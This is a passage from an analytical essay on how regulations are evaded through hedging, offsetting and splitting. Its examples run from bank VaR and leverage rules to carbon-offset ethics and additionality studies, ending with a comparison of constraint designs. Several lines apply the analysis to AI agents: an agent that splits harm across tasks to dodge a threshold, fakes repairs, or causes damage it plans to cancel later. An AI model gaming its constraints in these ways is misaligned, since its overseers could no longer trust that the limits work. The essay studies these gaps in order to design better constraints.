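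If the market has fallen during the year and the investor is close to the boundary between finishing at $90 and finishing at $40, the limit also leads her to buy more stocks than she otherwise would, in the hope of getting back to $90. In Basak and Shapiro's model of a whole market, this makes prices more volatile when the market is down.

Later models are more favourable to VaR limits. *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, by Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, found that investors with VaR limits tend to make the market less volatile, as regulators intend, though in some cases the limits make extreme losses more likely. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, by Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), lets prices jump suddenly as well as drift. The investor then insures against more of the worst outcomes, which reduces the problem. The exact effect of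 a VaR limit therefore depends on how prices behave.

All of these investors bear their own losses. A bank's shareholders can't lose more than they put in, and depositors, insurers or taxpayers bear the rest. A bank therefore has more reason than these investors to leave the worst outcomes uninsured.

### Expected shortfall

Basak and Shapiro's fix is to limit the size of losses as well as their probability. Their rule caps the average shortfall below the floor, with each shortfall valued at what it would have cost to insure. An investor under this rule still falls below the floor in the worst outcomes, but she partly insures against them, so she has more left in those outcomes than she would without a limit.

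For an investor with the same preferences and a three-month horizon, losses in the worst 5% of outcomes were 1.9 times as large under a VaR limit as under a cap of 1% of her starting wealth. In many of the other cases, they were two to ten times as large. These ratios also depend on how strict the cap is, so they don't measure the benefit of changing the formula alone.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which drafts international banking standards, replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall in its *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019). Expected shortfall, also called CVaR, is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 2.5%.

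For the trader who sells insurance against a rare $100 million loss, the worst 2.5% of cases consist of 0.9% with that loss and 1.6% with a $1 million gain, so

expected shortfall = (0.9 × 100 − 1.6 × 1) / 2.5 = $35 million

If the trader sells ten times as much, this rises to $354 million, whereas the VaR would not have moved.

But a limit on expected shortfall would still let the trader enlarge both sides of an imperfect hedge. When daily changes follow a normal distribution, 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 2.33 for 99% VaR. The reported risk of the pair of $100 million positions would still be $0.33 million.

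The Basel Committee dealt with hedges separately. Under its standard formula, a bank must calculate its requirement three times, with medium, high and low correlations, and use the largest result. In the low case, a correlation of 0.99 becomes 0.98, which raises the standard deviation of the pair from $0.14 million to $0.20 million, so the pair would count as much as the single $20 million position. For banks that use their own models, the Committee gives only half credit for cancellation between broad types of risk, such as interest rates and share prices.

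These repairs have drawbacks. Expected shortfall averages the worst 2.5% of days, which is only about six in a year of about 250 trading days, so one unusual day can change it a lot. It is also harder to check against results than VaR. With VaR, a supervisor can count the days on which losses exceeded the figure, and the Committee still uses VaR for that check. Assuming lower correlations makes good hedges more expensive, so some banks will hedge less.

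### The leverage ratio

A leverage ratio divides a bank's highest-quality capital by its total exposure, without relying on a model of how prices move together. The international minimum is 3%. Loans and bonds count in full, however safe they are. Credit insurance the bank has sold counts at its notional amount. The bank can subtract insurance it has bought only if that insurance covers the same borrower or index and lasts at least as long.

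Under this rule, the trader who sold $100 million of insurance and hedged it with a different index has an exposure of at least $100 million and needs at least $3 million of capital. The trader with the $20 million position needs only about $0.6 million, although VaR had rated that position as riskier. If JPMorgan's $157 billion had all been insurance sold without a matching purchase, it would have required $4.7 billion of capital, which is less than the portfolio lost but far more than its VaR suggested.

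The main objection is that a gross limit treats safe and risky assets alike. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of capital, and regulators require 10% of RWA and a leverage ratio of 5%. (These are round numbers, not the actual rules.)

| Limits in force | Most corporate loans it can hold | Most government bonds it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based only | $50 billion | no limit |
| Leverage ratio only | $100 billion | $100 billion |
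| Both | $50 billion | $100 billion |

If the leverage ratio is the only limit, a bank that holds $100 billion of bonds can swap them all for higher-paying loans without needing more capital. If the risk-based limit also applies, the bank can swap only half. The risk-based limit therefore restricts the shift toward risk that the leverage ratio encourages. The leverage ratio, in turn, restricts growth in positions that the risk-based limit treats as safe or hedged. However, a bank well below its risk-based limit still has a reason to take more risk.

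*The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) compares European banks and finds some evidence that banks which had to raise their leverage ratios moved slightly toward riskier assets, but the benefit of the extra capital outweighed the added risk.

The leverage ratio also discourages business that is safe but requires a lot of assets, such as trading government bonds. This trading earns very little per dollar of assets, so a bank may stop doing it when each dollar needs capital. To ease this problem, US regulators left government bonds and deposits at the Federal Reserve out of the largest banks' leverage ratio for a year from April 2020, after the bonds had become very hard to trade.

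### Shrinking for the reporting date

A bank can also reduce its gross exposure only for the day on which it is measured. Many European banks reported their leverage as of the last day of each quarter, while large US banks had to average their assets over every day of the quarter. In *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015), Munyan studied a market in which banks borrow cash overnight against securities. Non-US banks cut their borrowing there by about $170 billion at the end of each quarter and raised it again soon afterwards.

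A quarter-end figure is then a poor guide to how much a bank borrows on other days. So even a gross count doesn't protect a rule if banks know when the count will happen. The Basel Committee responded in 2019 by requiring large banks to disclose daily averages for this kind of borrowing. Unlike with language models, an average is the stricter choice here, because a bank that cuts this borrowing for one day out of ninety barely changes the average.

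### The rules in 2026

The largest US banks have faced a lower leverage requirement since April 2026, under a rule that regulators completed in November 2025. The requirement fell from 5% to roughly 3.5–4.25% for the parent companies, and from 6% to at most 4% for their main banking subsidiaries. It is now 3% plus an amount that depends on the bank's importance to the financial system. The regulators wanted the leverage ratio to act as a backstop to the risk-based rules, so that it would stop discouraging banks from trading government bonds. The lower requirement answers the objection about safe assets, but it also leaves more room for hedged positions to grow before they reach the gross limit.

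Regulators have been slow to adopt expected shortfall. In 2025, the European Union postponed its version of the trading rules until January 2027. US regulators proposed their version in 2023 but had not adopted it by the end of 2025, more than thirteen years after JPMorgan's losses. US banks' trading requirements were still based largely on VaR at that point.

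## When is compensating for a harm as good as not causing it?

When a bank hedges, it bears the results of both positions itself, and it can check afterwards whether they cancelled. Pollution offsets are harder to judge. Even if the clean-up matches the pollution gram for gram, it may help people other than those the pollution harms. And no one can observe how much clean-up would have happened without the payment.

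Anyone who writes a pollution rule has to decide which offsets deserve credit, and that decision depends partly on ethics and partly on measurement.

### Broome's argument for offsetting

In *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, Broome (2012) bases an influential defence of carbon offsetting on the difference between goodness and justice. Duties of goodness are duties to make the world better, while duties of justice, such as the duty not to harm, are owed to particular people. A surgeon who kills a visitor and uses the visitor's organs to save five patients makes the world better but wrongs the visitor.

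Broome thinks people in rich countries commit an injustice when they emit greenhouse gases, because they knowingly harm others for their own benefit. By a rough estimate he cites, someone born in a rich country in 1950 will emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide over her life and shorten other people's lives by some months in total. She can't easily compensate the victims, who live all over the world and in future centuries, and nobody knows how much damage each tonne does.

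Offsetting avoids both problems. For each tonne an emitter releases, she pays someone to remove a tonne from the atmosphere or keep one out. Suppose the expected harm H depends only on G, the amount of gas in the air. If she emits e tonnes and offsets r, the expected harm is H(G + e − r), which equals H(G) when r = e. On Broome's view, she has harmed nobody in that case, so she owes no compensation. Offsetting costs her a few hundred dollars a year at the ten dollars a tonne he quotes.

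The argument assumes that r equals e and that matching the totals is morally enough. Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, rejects both. Broome himself concedes that it is hard to be sure the reductions people pay for really happen.

### A poisoned well

Suppose a dyer's workshop stands above the well in Easton, a village of 100 people. The well already contains 50 grams of a poison, and each gram gives each villager a 0.1% chance of a serious illness this year. The dyer's waste would add 10 grams of the same poison. Weston, another village of 100 people, has an identical well that also contains 50 grams of the poison.

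| What the dyer does | Risk per person in Easton | Risk per person in Weston | Expected illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her waste out of the ground | 5% | 5% | 10 |
| Pours it out and does nothing else | 6% | 5% | 11 |
| Filters it before it reaches the well | 5% | 5% | 10 |
| Pours it out and pays for treatment | 6% | 5% | 11 |
| Pours it out and removes 10 grams from Easton's well | 5% | 5% | 10 |
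| Pours it out and removes 10 grams from Weston's well | 6% | 4% | 10 |

In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson sort offsets by what happens to the victim. A filter that stops poison from reaching anyone prevents harm, so polluting with the filter in place is as good as not polluting. An AI agent that closes a door before the wind can break a vase prevents harm in the same way.

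If the pollution makes somebody ill, the dyer ought to compensate them by paying for treatment, but that person has still been ill, and on most views the payment doesn't make the pollution permissible. She would also have trouble identifying that person, because on average six people in Easton fall ill instead of five, and no doctor can tell which of the six would otherwise have been well.

Cleaning Weston's well benefits people other than Easton's villagers. John and colleagues compare this kind of offset to an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then donates enough to fire safety in poor countries to prevent as many deaths. *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, by Barry and Cullity, gives a milder example. Greg takes a motor boat out on one river, where it releases a toxin, and runs a toxin extractor in another. His boat makes the people downstream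 more likely to be poisoned, and it's unclear how he could justify that to them by pointing to the people he has protected elsewhere. Easton's villagers can object to the dyer for the same reason.

### Equal risk, different victims

The hardest case is when the dyer adds 10 grams of poison to Easton's well and takes 10 grams out. Each villager's risk stays at 5%. But the poison she adds won't end up in the same cups as the poison she removes would have, so someone who would have stayed healthy may fall ill, and someone else may be spared.

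Weather is chaotic, so adding greenhouse gas in one place and removing it in another will produce different storms decades later than doing neither, and these storms will kill different people. John and colleagues take this point from Broome's own later work and conclude that carbon offsetting, like the arsonist's donation, harms some people and benefits others.

Barry and Cullity reply with the example of a lottery. Someone will draw a ball from a bag to decide which of 100 people suffers a harm, and you shake the bag just before the draw. There's a 99% chance that you have changed who gets hurt, but you haven't raised anyone's chance of being hurt. Even pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing probably changes who has accidents later, because it alters the timing of many drivers' journeys. Barry and Cullity argue that shaking the bag isn't reckless, because recklessness depends on the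 risks a person could know about.

John and colleagues give a counterexample to this too. A mercenary fires into the air so that the bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians. She then regrets it and throws the crowd her bulletproof vest, which lowers each person's risk by as much as the bullets raised it. No one's risk is higher than before she fired, but she has clearly acted wrongly.

The example shows that keeping everyone's risk the same doesn't excuse every action. But the mercenary was trying to kill people when she fired, and a rule can forbid that whatever she does afterwards. The dyer is only trying to get rid of her waste. For pollution and other unintended side effects, keeping everyone's risk the same seems a good enough standard.

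The timing also has to match. Barry and Cullity accept that people usually offset some time after they emit, and that the gas does extra harm in between. If emissions stay in the air for 1,000 years and the offsets come a year late, about a thousandth of the harm remains. They start from an estimate that a person's lifetime emissions cause the loss of six months of life, so the remaining harm is about four hours of lost life. Delay matters more with a poisoned well. If villagers drink the poison within a week, removing 10 grams a month later doesn't help them.

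In *Offsetting and Past Emissions*, Tank argues for a more demanding duty. Carbon dioxide lasts so long that old emissions go on doing harm, and he concludes that justice requires people to bring their lifetime net emissions to zero, which means offsetting what they emitted years ago.

### Clean-up already owed, and paying others to stop

If the villagers have already hired the dyer to remove 10 grams of the old poison, she can't count that removal against her own waste, because she was already obliged to do it. Barry and Cullity therefore measure her effect against a well with those 10 grams already removed, and by that baseline she has added 10 grams.

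Barry and Cullity also deny credit for paying other people not to pollute. If a neighbour is about to pour 10 grams into Easton's well, the dyer could pay him not to and then pour in her own 10. The well would end up with 60 grams, the same as if she had stayed at home. But Barry and Cullity compare this with a well that neither of them pollutes, which would contain 50. On their view, removing carbon from the air can make emitting permissible, but paying somebody else to emit less generally can't. This would exclude most of the projects Broome had in mind, such as wind farms and efficient cooking stoves.

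In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Berkey thinks this is too strict. His counterexample is about a river, but it also works for the well. Suppose removing 10 grams costs $100, and the neighbour will stay at home if paid $50.

- If the dyer removes 10 grams and the neighbour pollutes, the well ends up with 60 grams.
- If she pays off the neighbour and removes nothing, it also ends up with 60.
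- If she pays him off and spends the other $50 on removing 5 grams, it ends up with 55.

The last plan costs the same as the first and is better for everyone who drinks the water. Barry and Cullity's baseline permits the first and forbids the last, because 55 is more than 50. Berkey proposes instead that a polluter should spend at least what full removal would cost, in whatever way reduces the risk most. The polluter then can't save money by taking advantage of other people's wrongdoing.

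Berkey's proposal gives better results in his example, but it would be hard to turn into a regulation. Spending is easy to inflate, for instance by overpaying a friendly contractor. Once paying others not to pollute earns credit, neighbours also have a reason to threaten to pollute.

### Can a wrong be bought off?

Foerster, in *Moral Offsetting*, considers Jeff, who eats meat and gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities, enough to prevent as much harm as his diet causes. Foerster counts this as moral offsetting only if the bad action still harms someone, the good action was possible without the bad one, and Jeff donates to make up for eating meat. By this definition, cleaning Weston's well is an offset, but the dyer's filter isn't.

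He then distinguishes a donation that makes eating meat permissible from one that only stops Jeff from being a worse person overall. Foerster argues that the second is possible, provided that Jeff is at least partly moved by concern for animals. Whether the first is possible depends on the moral theory. A Kantian would probably say no, because a good deed toward one person doesn't change how you treated another. For a regulator, only permission matters, because a dyer who cleans Weston's well may deserve less blame but still leaves 60 grams in Easton's water.

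A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, will say that only the last column of the table matters. Cleaning Weston's well prevents as much illness as the filter does. If the money for a filter could instead remove 20 grams in Weston, the expected number of illnesses there would fall to three and the total to nine. A rule requiring the filter would then cause one extra illness a year.

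But the dyer could both filter her waste and clean Weston's well. Foerster shows that consequentialists disagree about whether this matters. Possibilists condemn the pollution because they compare her conduct with the best set of actions open to her. Actualists compare it with what she would have done otherwise, so they permit the pollution if she would never have helped Weston without polluting Easton. A regulator has good reason to side with the actualists, since a rule has to work given how people actually behave.

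The consequentialist answer, on which only totals matter, implies that people should emit freely and give to a tuberculosis charity instead of buying carbon offsets. By Broome's figures, a few hundred dollars a year spent on offsets lengthens other people's lives by a day or two, while the same money could cure someone's tuberculosis and give her many more years. Broome accepts that donating would do more good, but he thinks it leaves the injustice of emitting in place. Barry and Cullity agree that someone who could remove a serious risk can't usually justify imposing it by spending the money on helping others instead.

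John and colleagues add that if helping one person can excuse harming another, it's hard to limit which harms can be excused. There could be a series of actions, each slightly more likely to be a murder than the one before. If a donation can excuse one of these, it would be arbitrary to say that no donation, however large, could excuse the next. Repeated often enough, this reasoning implies that a large enough donation excuses murder, so they conclude that no offset of this kind works. The argument is stronger against a moral theory than against a regulation, because laws often draw somewhat arbitrary lines, such as speed limits. A regulator could credit the work in Weston and still set a maximum risk for each person in Easton that no offset can raise.

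### Wind farms that investors would have built anyway

So far the dyer has known exactly how much poison she removed. In practice, an offset earns credit for the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the payment. Nobody can observe that second baseline outcome, so any error in estimating it becomes an error in the credit. An AI agent's impact penalty also depends on a baseline that nobody can observe.

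The Clean Development Mechanism is a United Nations programme that let polluters in rich countries meet part of their emission limits by buying credits from projects in developing countries. To qualify, a project had to be additional, meaning that it would not have been built without the credits. The developer of a wind farm, for example, had to show that the farm's rate of return would be too low to attract investors without the credits and high enough with them. Suppose investors require a return of 12%, and a developer reports 11% without credits and 13% with them. If the true return without credits is 12.5%, investors would have built the farm anyway, but the authorities had no way to verify such figures.

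Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, checked this without estimating anyone's profits. They collected data on 1,346 wind farms built in India between 1992 and 2013, 476 of them registered for credits. For each registered farm, they looked for one without credits, built in the same state and year, that was smaller, in a less windy place and farther from the grid. If investors built the worse farm without credits, they would very likely have built the better one without them too.

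In 2011, for example, a registered 91.8-megawatt wind farm opened at Jangi in Gujarat. Investors finished a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits the same year at Surajbari, ten miles away, although its site was less windy and three miles farther from a substation.

Calel and colleagues found 257 registered farms like Jangi, which had received 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. If polluters used all of these credits to emit more, they released an extra 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A lottery among the farms would have given fewer credits to projects that didn't need them. Calel and colleagues think the actual selection did worse partly because the Indian authorities favoured large farms in good locations, which were the most likely to make money without credits.

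The 52% is a minimum, since the method misses any unneeded credit that has no suitable farm to compare with. The remaining farms could have made up for the loss only if each of their credits represented 2.12 tonnes instead of one, which would require them to be responsible for half of all the wind power India built without credits. This evidence is much better than the programme's own paperwork, though it covers only one technology in one country. Calel and colleagues' extrapolation to 6.1 billion tonnes worldwide is much less certain.

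Agents can also manipulate baselines, as the neighbour might by threatening to pollute. Calel and colleagues describe earlier research on HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making some refrigerants. Factories in China and Russia ran overtime to make more of it, because the credits for destroying it were worth much more than the refrigerant.

### How much do carbon credits deliver?

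*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and Kontoleon, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects with 51 studies of similar work that didn't earn credits. It included only experiments and rigorous observational studies. The credited projects account for about a fifth of all credits issued, or almost a billion tonnes.

Probst and colleagues estimate that less than 16% of these credits represent real reductions. The last column below applies their figures to the factory in the first section, which emits 100 units, buys 90 credits and reports 10.

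| Type of project | Share of credits that are real | Factory's true net emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% | 39 |
| Avoiding deforestation | 25% | 78 |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% | 86 |
| Efficient cooking stoves | 11% | 90 |
| Wind power | no significant reduction | about 100 |
| Improved forest management | no significant reduction | about 100 |

HFC-23 does best despite its history. One likely reason is that a factory gains little from destroying the gas unless somebody pays or forces it to, whereas a wind farm also sells electricity.

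The figures don't cover the other four-fifths of credits, and some are based on uncredited projects, which may differ from credited ones. But the gaps are so large that most of these project types would still fall short even if the figures were moderately wrong.

Crediting only removals, as Barry and Cullity's ethics might suggest, wouldn't be enough either. According to 10 New Insights in Climate Science, a review of recent research, tree-planting and soil projects also overstate how much carbon they store, and often would have happened anyway. Newer programmes have the same problem. VoxDev notes that the Paris Agreement's market and the new Chinese and Indian markets allow offsets under rules similar to the Clean Development Mechanism's.

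### Matching clean electricity by the year or by the hour

Many companies offset their electricity use by buying as much clean power in a year as they consume. Suppose a factory uses 50 megawatt-hours by day and 50 by night, and buys 100 megawatt-hours of solar power, all generated by day. Under annual matching its unmatched use is

max(100 − 100, 0) = 0

Under hourly matching, surplus power at noon can't pay for power at midnight, so with one day period and one night period the unmatched use is

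max(50 − 100, 0) + max(50 − 0, 0) = 50

The hourly rule takes the positive part before adding up, as the stricter constraints on language models do.

In *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies* (2024), Xu, Ricks and colleagues simulated how the US power system would respond to each rule. Annual matching had zero or nearly zero long-run effect on emissions, even when the power came from new local plants. Hourly matching reduced emissions significantly.

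A new clean power plant may not be additional if it replaces one that investors would have built anyway. In a question-and-answer document for a webinar on ESIG's *System-Level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement Strategies* (2023), the researchers explain that state laws in the western US required renewable power, excluding hydro, equal to about 34% of demand. In their model, the supply reached 43% without any voluntary buyers. A company that buys from this surplus can report clean power without causing anyone to build more of it. A company that matches its electricity use with clean power every hour also has to pay for clean power when it is scarce, and the market is less likely to supply that power without such buyers.

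Hourly matching also costs more. Utility Dive reports that the premium may exceed $20 per megawatt-hour, which would be more than $2,000 for the factory's 100 megawatt-hours.

These results come from a model, and not everyone accepts them. EPRI's *System Effects of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement* used a different model and also found that annual matching does less than hourly matching, though annual matching still had some effect. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2025) argues that such models have important limitations and disputes the conclusion that whole classes of voluntary buying are useless. The claim that hourly matching does more than annual matching is therefore better supported than the claim that annual matching achieves nothing. The effect of voluntary buying also depends on other laws, as Xu and colleagues found that government standards for clean electricity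 can make every form of it more effective.

### When should an offset earn credit?

An offset can reasonably earn full credit if it meets these conditions:

- The harm is a side effect that nobody intended.
- The offset protects the same people, so that nobody's risk rises.
- It takes effect before much of the harm has happened.
- It would not have happened without the credit, and the polluter didn't already owe it.
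- Neither the buyer nor the seller can earn more credit by planning or threatening more harm.

Removing 10 grams from Easton's well meets all five conditions if the dyer does it promptly and nobody else was going to do it. Carbon removal can come close to meeting the first three, because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and stays there for centuries. The evidence on carbon credits mostly concerns failures to meet the fourth condition, and the HFC-23 case fails the fifth.

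A regulator could give partial credit to offsets that are only partly additional. If 16% of credits are real, a polluter would have to buy 100/16 = 6.25 of them for each unit it emits. But a discount based on an average gives polluters a reason to buy the cheapest credits, which are probably worse than average, and no discount can make up for a project that achieves nothing. It would be safer to credit only projects that couldn't find money elsewhere, as Malte Toetzke, one of Probst's co-authors, suggests in a statement from his university, TUM (2024).

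Toetzke expects that this would raise the price of credits and push companies to cut their own emissions instead. The factory in the first section earns 5 dollars for each unit it emits, so it would cut its emissions if it had to buy 6.25 one-dollar credits per unit.

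## Which constraint designs survive hedging, offsetting and splitting?

A regulator can check a single clean-up project against those five conditions. A rule that applies to thousands of firms, or to an AI agent that chooses among millions of actions, can't rely on someone checking every move, so a lot depends on how the rule counts.

### What the rule leaves out

Suppose a factory releases an amount a of waste through a metered chimney and an amount b through an unmetered pipe. The factory's profit and the harm both depend only on the total, T = a + b, and sending waste through the pipe instead of the chimney costs nothing.

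Let T₀ be the total the factory would choose with no rule, and suppose a new rule limits a to c, which is less than T₀. The factory can choose

a = c, b = T₀ − c

This plan meets the limit and keeps the total at T₀, so the profit and the harm are the same as before. T₀ was the factory's most profitable total, so no other permitted plan earns more, and the rule is vacuous however low c is.

The argument also holds for a required minimum if b can be negative, as it is when an executive bets against shares she has to hold. It would still hold if the factory had a hundred outlets and the rule counted 99 of them, provided the uncounted outlet had room for all the waste.

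Moving an activity usually costs something, though. Suppose a total of T units is worth 10T − T²/2 dollars to the factory. An extra unit is then worth 10 − T dollars, so with no rule the factory emits 10 units. The rule limits the chimney to 4 units, and each unit the factory diverts to the pipe costs it k dollars. The factory diverts waste until an extra unit is worth only k, so for any k up to 6,

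T = 10 − k

If the harm equals the total emitted, the rule delivers a fraction (10 − T)/(10 − 4) = k/6 of the intended harm reduction.

| Cost of diverting a unit | Total emitted | Share delivered | Spent on diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 0% | $0 |
| $1.50 | 8.5 | 25% | $6.75 |
| $3 | 7 | 50% | $9 |
| $6 | 4 | 100% | $0 |

The limit of 4 doesn't appear in the formula for T. If diversion costs $3 a unit and the regulator cuts the limit from 4 to 2, the factory still emits 7 units but diverts 5 of them instead of 3. The regulator can therefore reduce the harm by making diversion more expensive, but not by tightening the limit. A half-closed loophole also wastes the most money, because the factory's total spending on diversion is highest at $3 a unit.

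The result is worse if the uncounted outlet does more damage. If each unit from the pipe does twice as much harm as a unit from the chimney, then at $3 the factory sends 4 units up the chimney and 3 through the pipe, and the harm is 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, the same as with no rule.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in this exact form. The closest work is Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of employees' pay in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, in which how burdensome a worker finds her job depends only on the total attention she gives to all her tasks. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the example of a salesperson whose employer can measure her sales but not her effect on the firm's reputation. If she can move her attention freely between the two and the firm needs both, the employer should pay no sales bonus, because any bonus would draw her attention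 away from the firm's reputation.

This suggests that a regulator who can't count an important channel should sometimes weaken the rule on the others. That would be right for the factory if the pipe were much dirtier than the chimney and the regulator couldn't meter the pipe.

### Burdens that reward splitting or merging

Let f(x) be the burden that a rule puts on an activity of size x, such as a fee or the cost of writing a report. Splitting an activity never pays if

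f(x + y) ≤ f(x) + f(y)

for all sizes x and y. Mathematicians call such a function subadditive. If the inequality runs the other way, merging two activities never pays. Neither splitting nor merging pays only if the two sides are always equal, in which case f is additive.

The table compares one activity of size 12 with four of size 3.

| Rule | Burden on one activity of 12 | Burden on four of 3 | What pays |
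|---|---|---|---|
| Report costing $5 for anything above 10 | $5 | $0 | splitting |
| $1 for each unit above 10 | $2 | $0 | splitting |
| Flat fee of $5 per activity | $5 | $20 | merging |
| $0.50 per unit | $6 | $6 | neither |

The first rule can also reward merging. Two activities of size 12 require two reports, while one of size 24 requires only one.

The burden f(x) on an activity of size x is additive only if it is proportional to size. If f is additive, an activity n times as large has n times the burden, and an nth part of it has an nth of the burden. So the burden on one unit determines the burden on every rational number of units. Since burdens are never negative, a larger activity can't have a smaller burden than a part of it, so f(x) = kx must also hold for the irrational sizes in between. Any rule with a threshold, an allowance or a flat fee therefore gives somebody a reason to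 split or merge activities.

The usual fix is to keep the threshold but apply it to the sum of related parts. The burden on the four activities is then f(3 + 3 + 3 + 3) = f(12) = $5, however the agent divides the 12 units. The EU does this when it adds together the compute from separate stages of training. But the regulator has to decide which parts are related. A definition that is too narrow lets the agent avoid the threshold by giving one part to a friend, while one that is too broad requires four strangers with 3 units each to file a report.

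*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) lists subadditivity as one of four properties that any sound measure of financial risk should have. A measure is subadditive if the risk it assigns to two positions together is never more than the sum of their separate risks. One reason the paper gives for this requirement is that people could otherwise get around a limit by splitting their positions. If an exchange demands a larger deposit for two risks together than the sum of the deposits for each, a trader who wants both can open two accounts. A firm might likewise break itself up into two companies to reduce the capital it needs.

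Subadditivity doesn't prevent hedging. Expected shortfall is subadditive, but a limit on it still lets a trader enlarge both sides of an imperfect hedge.

The inequalities are reversed for rewards, because agents want larger rewards. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) studies Bitcoin, which rewards "miners" for the computing power they contribute. A miner can easily pose as several by opening more accounts. The paper proves that dividing the reward in proportion to computing power is the only rule that always pays out the whole reward, treats miners alike, and discourages both splitting and a basic form of merging.

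Suppose two miners each contribute 2 units of power, and one of them splits hers between two accounts with 1 unit each. Under the proportional rule, her combined share of the rewards stays at one half. If rewards depended on the square of each account's power, her share would fall to 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3, and if they depended on the square root, it would rise to 2/(2 + 1.41) = 59%. A rule based on squares therefore discourages splitting but rewards merging, and one based on square roots does the reverse.

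The proof assumes that miners care only about their average reward. Miners who dislike risk have a reason to pool their power under any rule that gives the whole reward to one randomly chosen winner. Chen and colleagues show that splitting each reward among the miners in fixed proportions solves this problem. A regulator will probably face a similar problem, since companies merge and split for many reasons unrelated to its rule.

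### Linear incentives

An agent can also move activity between periods. Holmström describes a salesperson who gets a bonus if she exceeds a monthly target. If she has already met the target, or is far from it near the end of the month, she may delay her remaining sales to get a head start on the next month.

Suppose a salesperson gets a $1,000 bonus for making at least 10 sales in a month, and she could make 8 sales in May and 8 in June. If she delays two of the May sales until June, she sells 6 and then 10 and gets the bonus, though her total is still 16. With a commission of $100 per sale instead, she would earn $1,600 either way and have no reason to delay.

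Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, found conditions under which a linear scheme of this kind is the best an employer can offer. They attribute this partly to the agent's wide range of actions, which lets it exploit more complicated schemes. In a contrasting model by the economist James Mirrlees, the worker chooses how hard to work only once, and the employer can get almost ideal results by setting a low cutoff and severely punishing anyone who falls below it. The cutoff works poorly once the worker can watch her results and adjust. By the same reasoning, a threshold that works on a simple AI agent may fail on one with more options.

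Linear incentives don't fix a bad measure. If a rule gives credit for worthless offsets, paying the same amount for each one makes them all equally profitable. Many safety duties also can't be linear. A government could charge developers the same fee for each unit of compute, and no one would gain by splitting a training run. But a developer can't usefully perform a tenth of a safety test. Duties like this need a threshold, so they also need a rule for adding up the parts of a split run.

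### Credit for repair

A rule can block offsetting by taking the positive part of each item before summing them, as the rectified constraints on language models do. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent also gets no credit for undoing past effects.

If no later action can lower the damage total, the constraint gives an agent no reason to repair damage it has caused, because the total stays the same either way. But any total that rewards repair also makes planned damage count for less, because the agent can cause damage now and plan to cancel it later.

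The designer can choose how much to lower it. Suppose an agent pays $6 for each unit of damage and gets back p dollars for each unit it repairs, and that repairing a unit costs $2. Damage without repair costs the agent $6, and damage followed by repair costs

6 − p + 2 = 8 − p

The agent repairs damage it has caused if the payment p is more than $2. It would cause damage just to collect the payment only if p were more than $8. The factories that made extra HFC-23 paid nothing to make it, so any payment above the cost of destroying it made the extra production profitable.

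Fake repairs are harder to deal with. If the agent can fake a repair for $1, it will do that rather than spend $2 on a real one, whatever the value of p. If inspections raise the cost of a fake to $5, the agent will choose real repair. With p between $2 and $5, it won't fake repairs even when it has no real ones left to make. A designer should therefore give credit for repair only where faking costs more than repairing.

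Taking the positive part can also reward splitting. If a rule allows each task up to 10 units of harm and counts only the excess, an agent that does 12 units of harm in one task has an excess of 2. If it spreads the same harm evenly over four tasks, it has no excess. This can't happen when the limit for each item is zero, as in the rectified constraints.

### Seven designs compared

| Design | What it blocks | What it costs | What remains open |
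|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up related parts, as in the EU's compute count | splitting | tracing parts and sharing records | parts that look unrelated, and inputs that don't count |
| No credit for good actions, as in rectified constraints | offsetting and averaging | the reward for repair | splitting, if each item has an allowance |
| Limit on net exposure over all positions | hedging | access to every account, and a model of what cancels | hidden accounts and errors in the model |
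| Paired gross and net limits, as with banks' leverage ratios | unlimited growth of imperfect hedges | some safe, high-volume business | growth up to the gross limit |
| Hedging ban | hedging, whatever the contract | some useful hedges, and policing | secret hedges, and hedges after the ban ends |
| Duties triggered by a company's size | splitting within the company | paperwork for large, harmless companies | small companies, and splitting the company itself |
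| Standard based on purpose | any move made to evade the rule | proof of intent, and less certainty | moves with a plausible excuse or no intent behind them |

No design in the table blocks every move, but some work much better together. Suppose a bank has a net limit of $20 million and its positions can each gain or lose up to 5%. If its hedges work, the most it can lose is 5% of $20 million, or $1 million. If they fail and both sides lose money, the net limit doesn't cap the loss. Adding a gross limit of $200 million caps it at $10 million. The gross limit can be high enough to leave room for hedging because the net limit already restricts unhedged positions.

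A purpose-based standard is the only design in the table that covers tricks nobody has thought of yet. The United States has four decades of experience with such a standard.

### Structuring law in the United States

Since 1970, US law has provided for banks to report large cash transactions to the government. Customers soon learned to split transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, a page from its manual for prosecutors, several appeals courts did not consider this a crime. Congress prohibited the practice, known as structuring, in October 1986.

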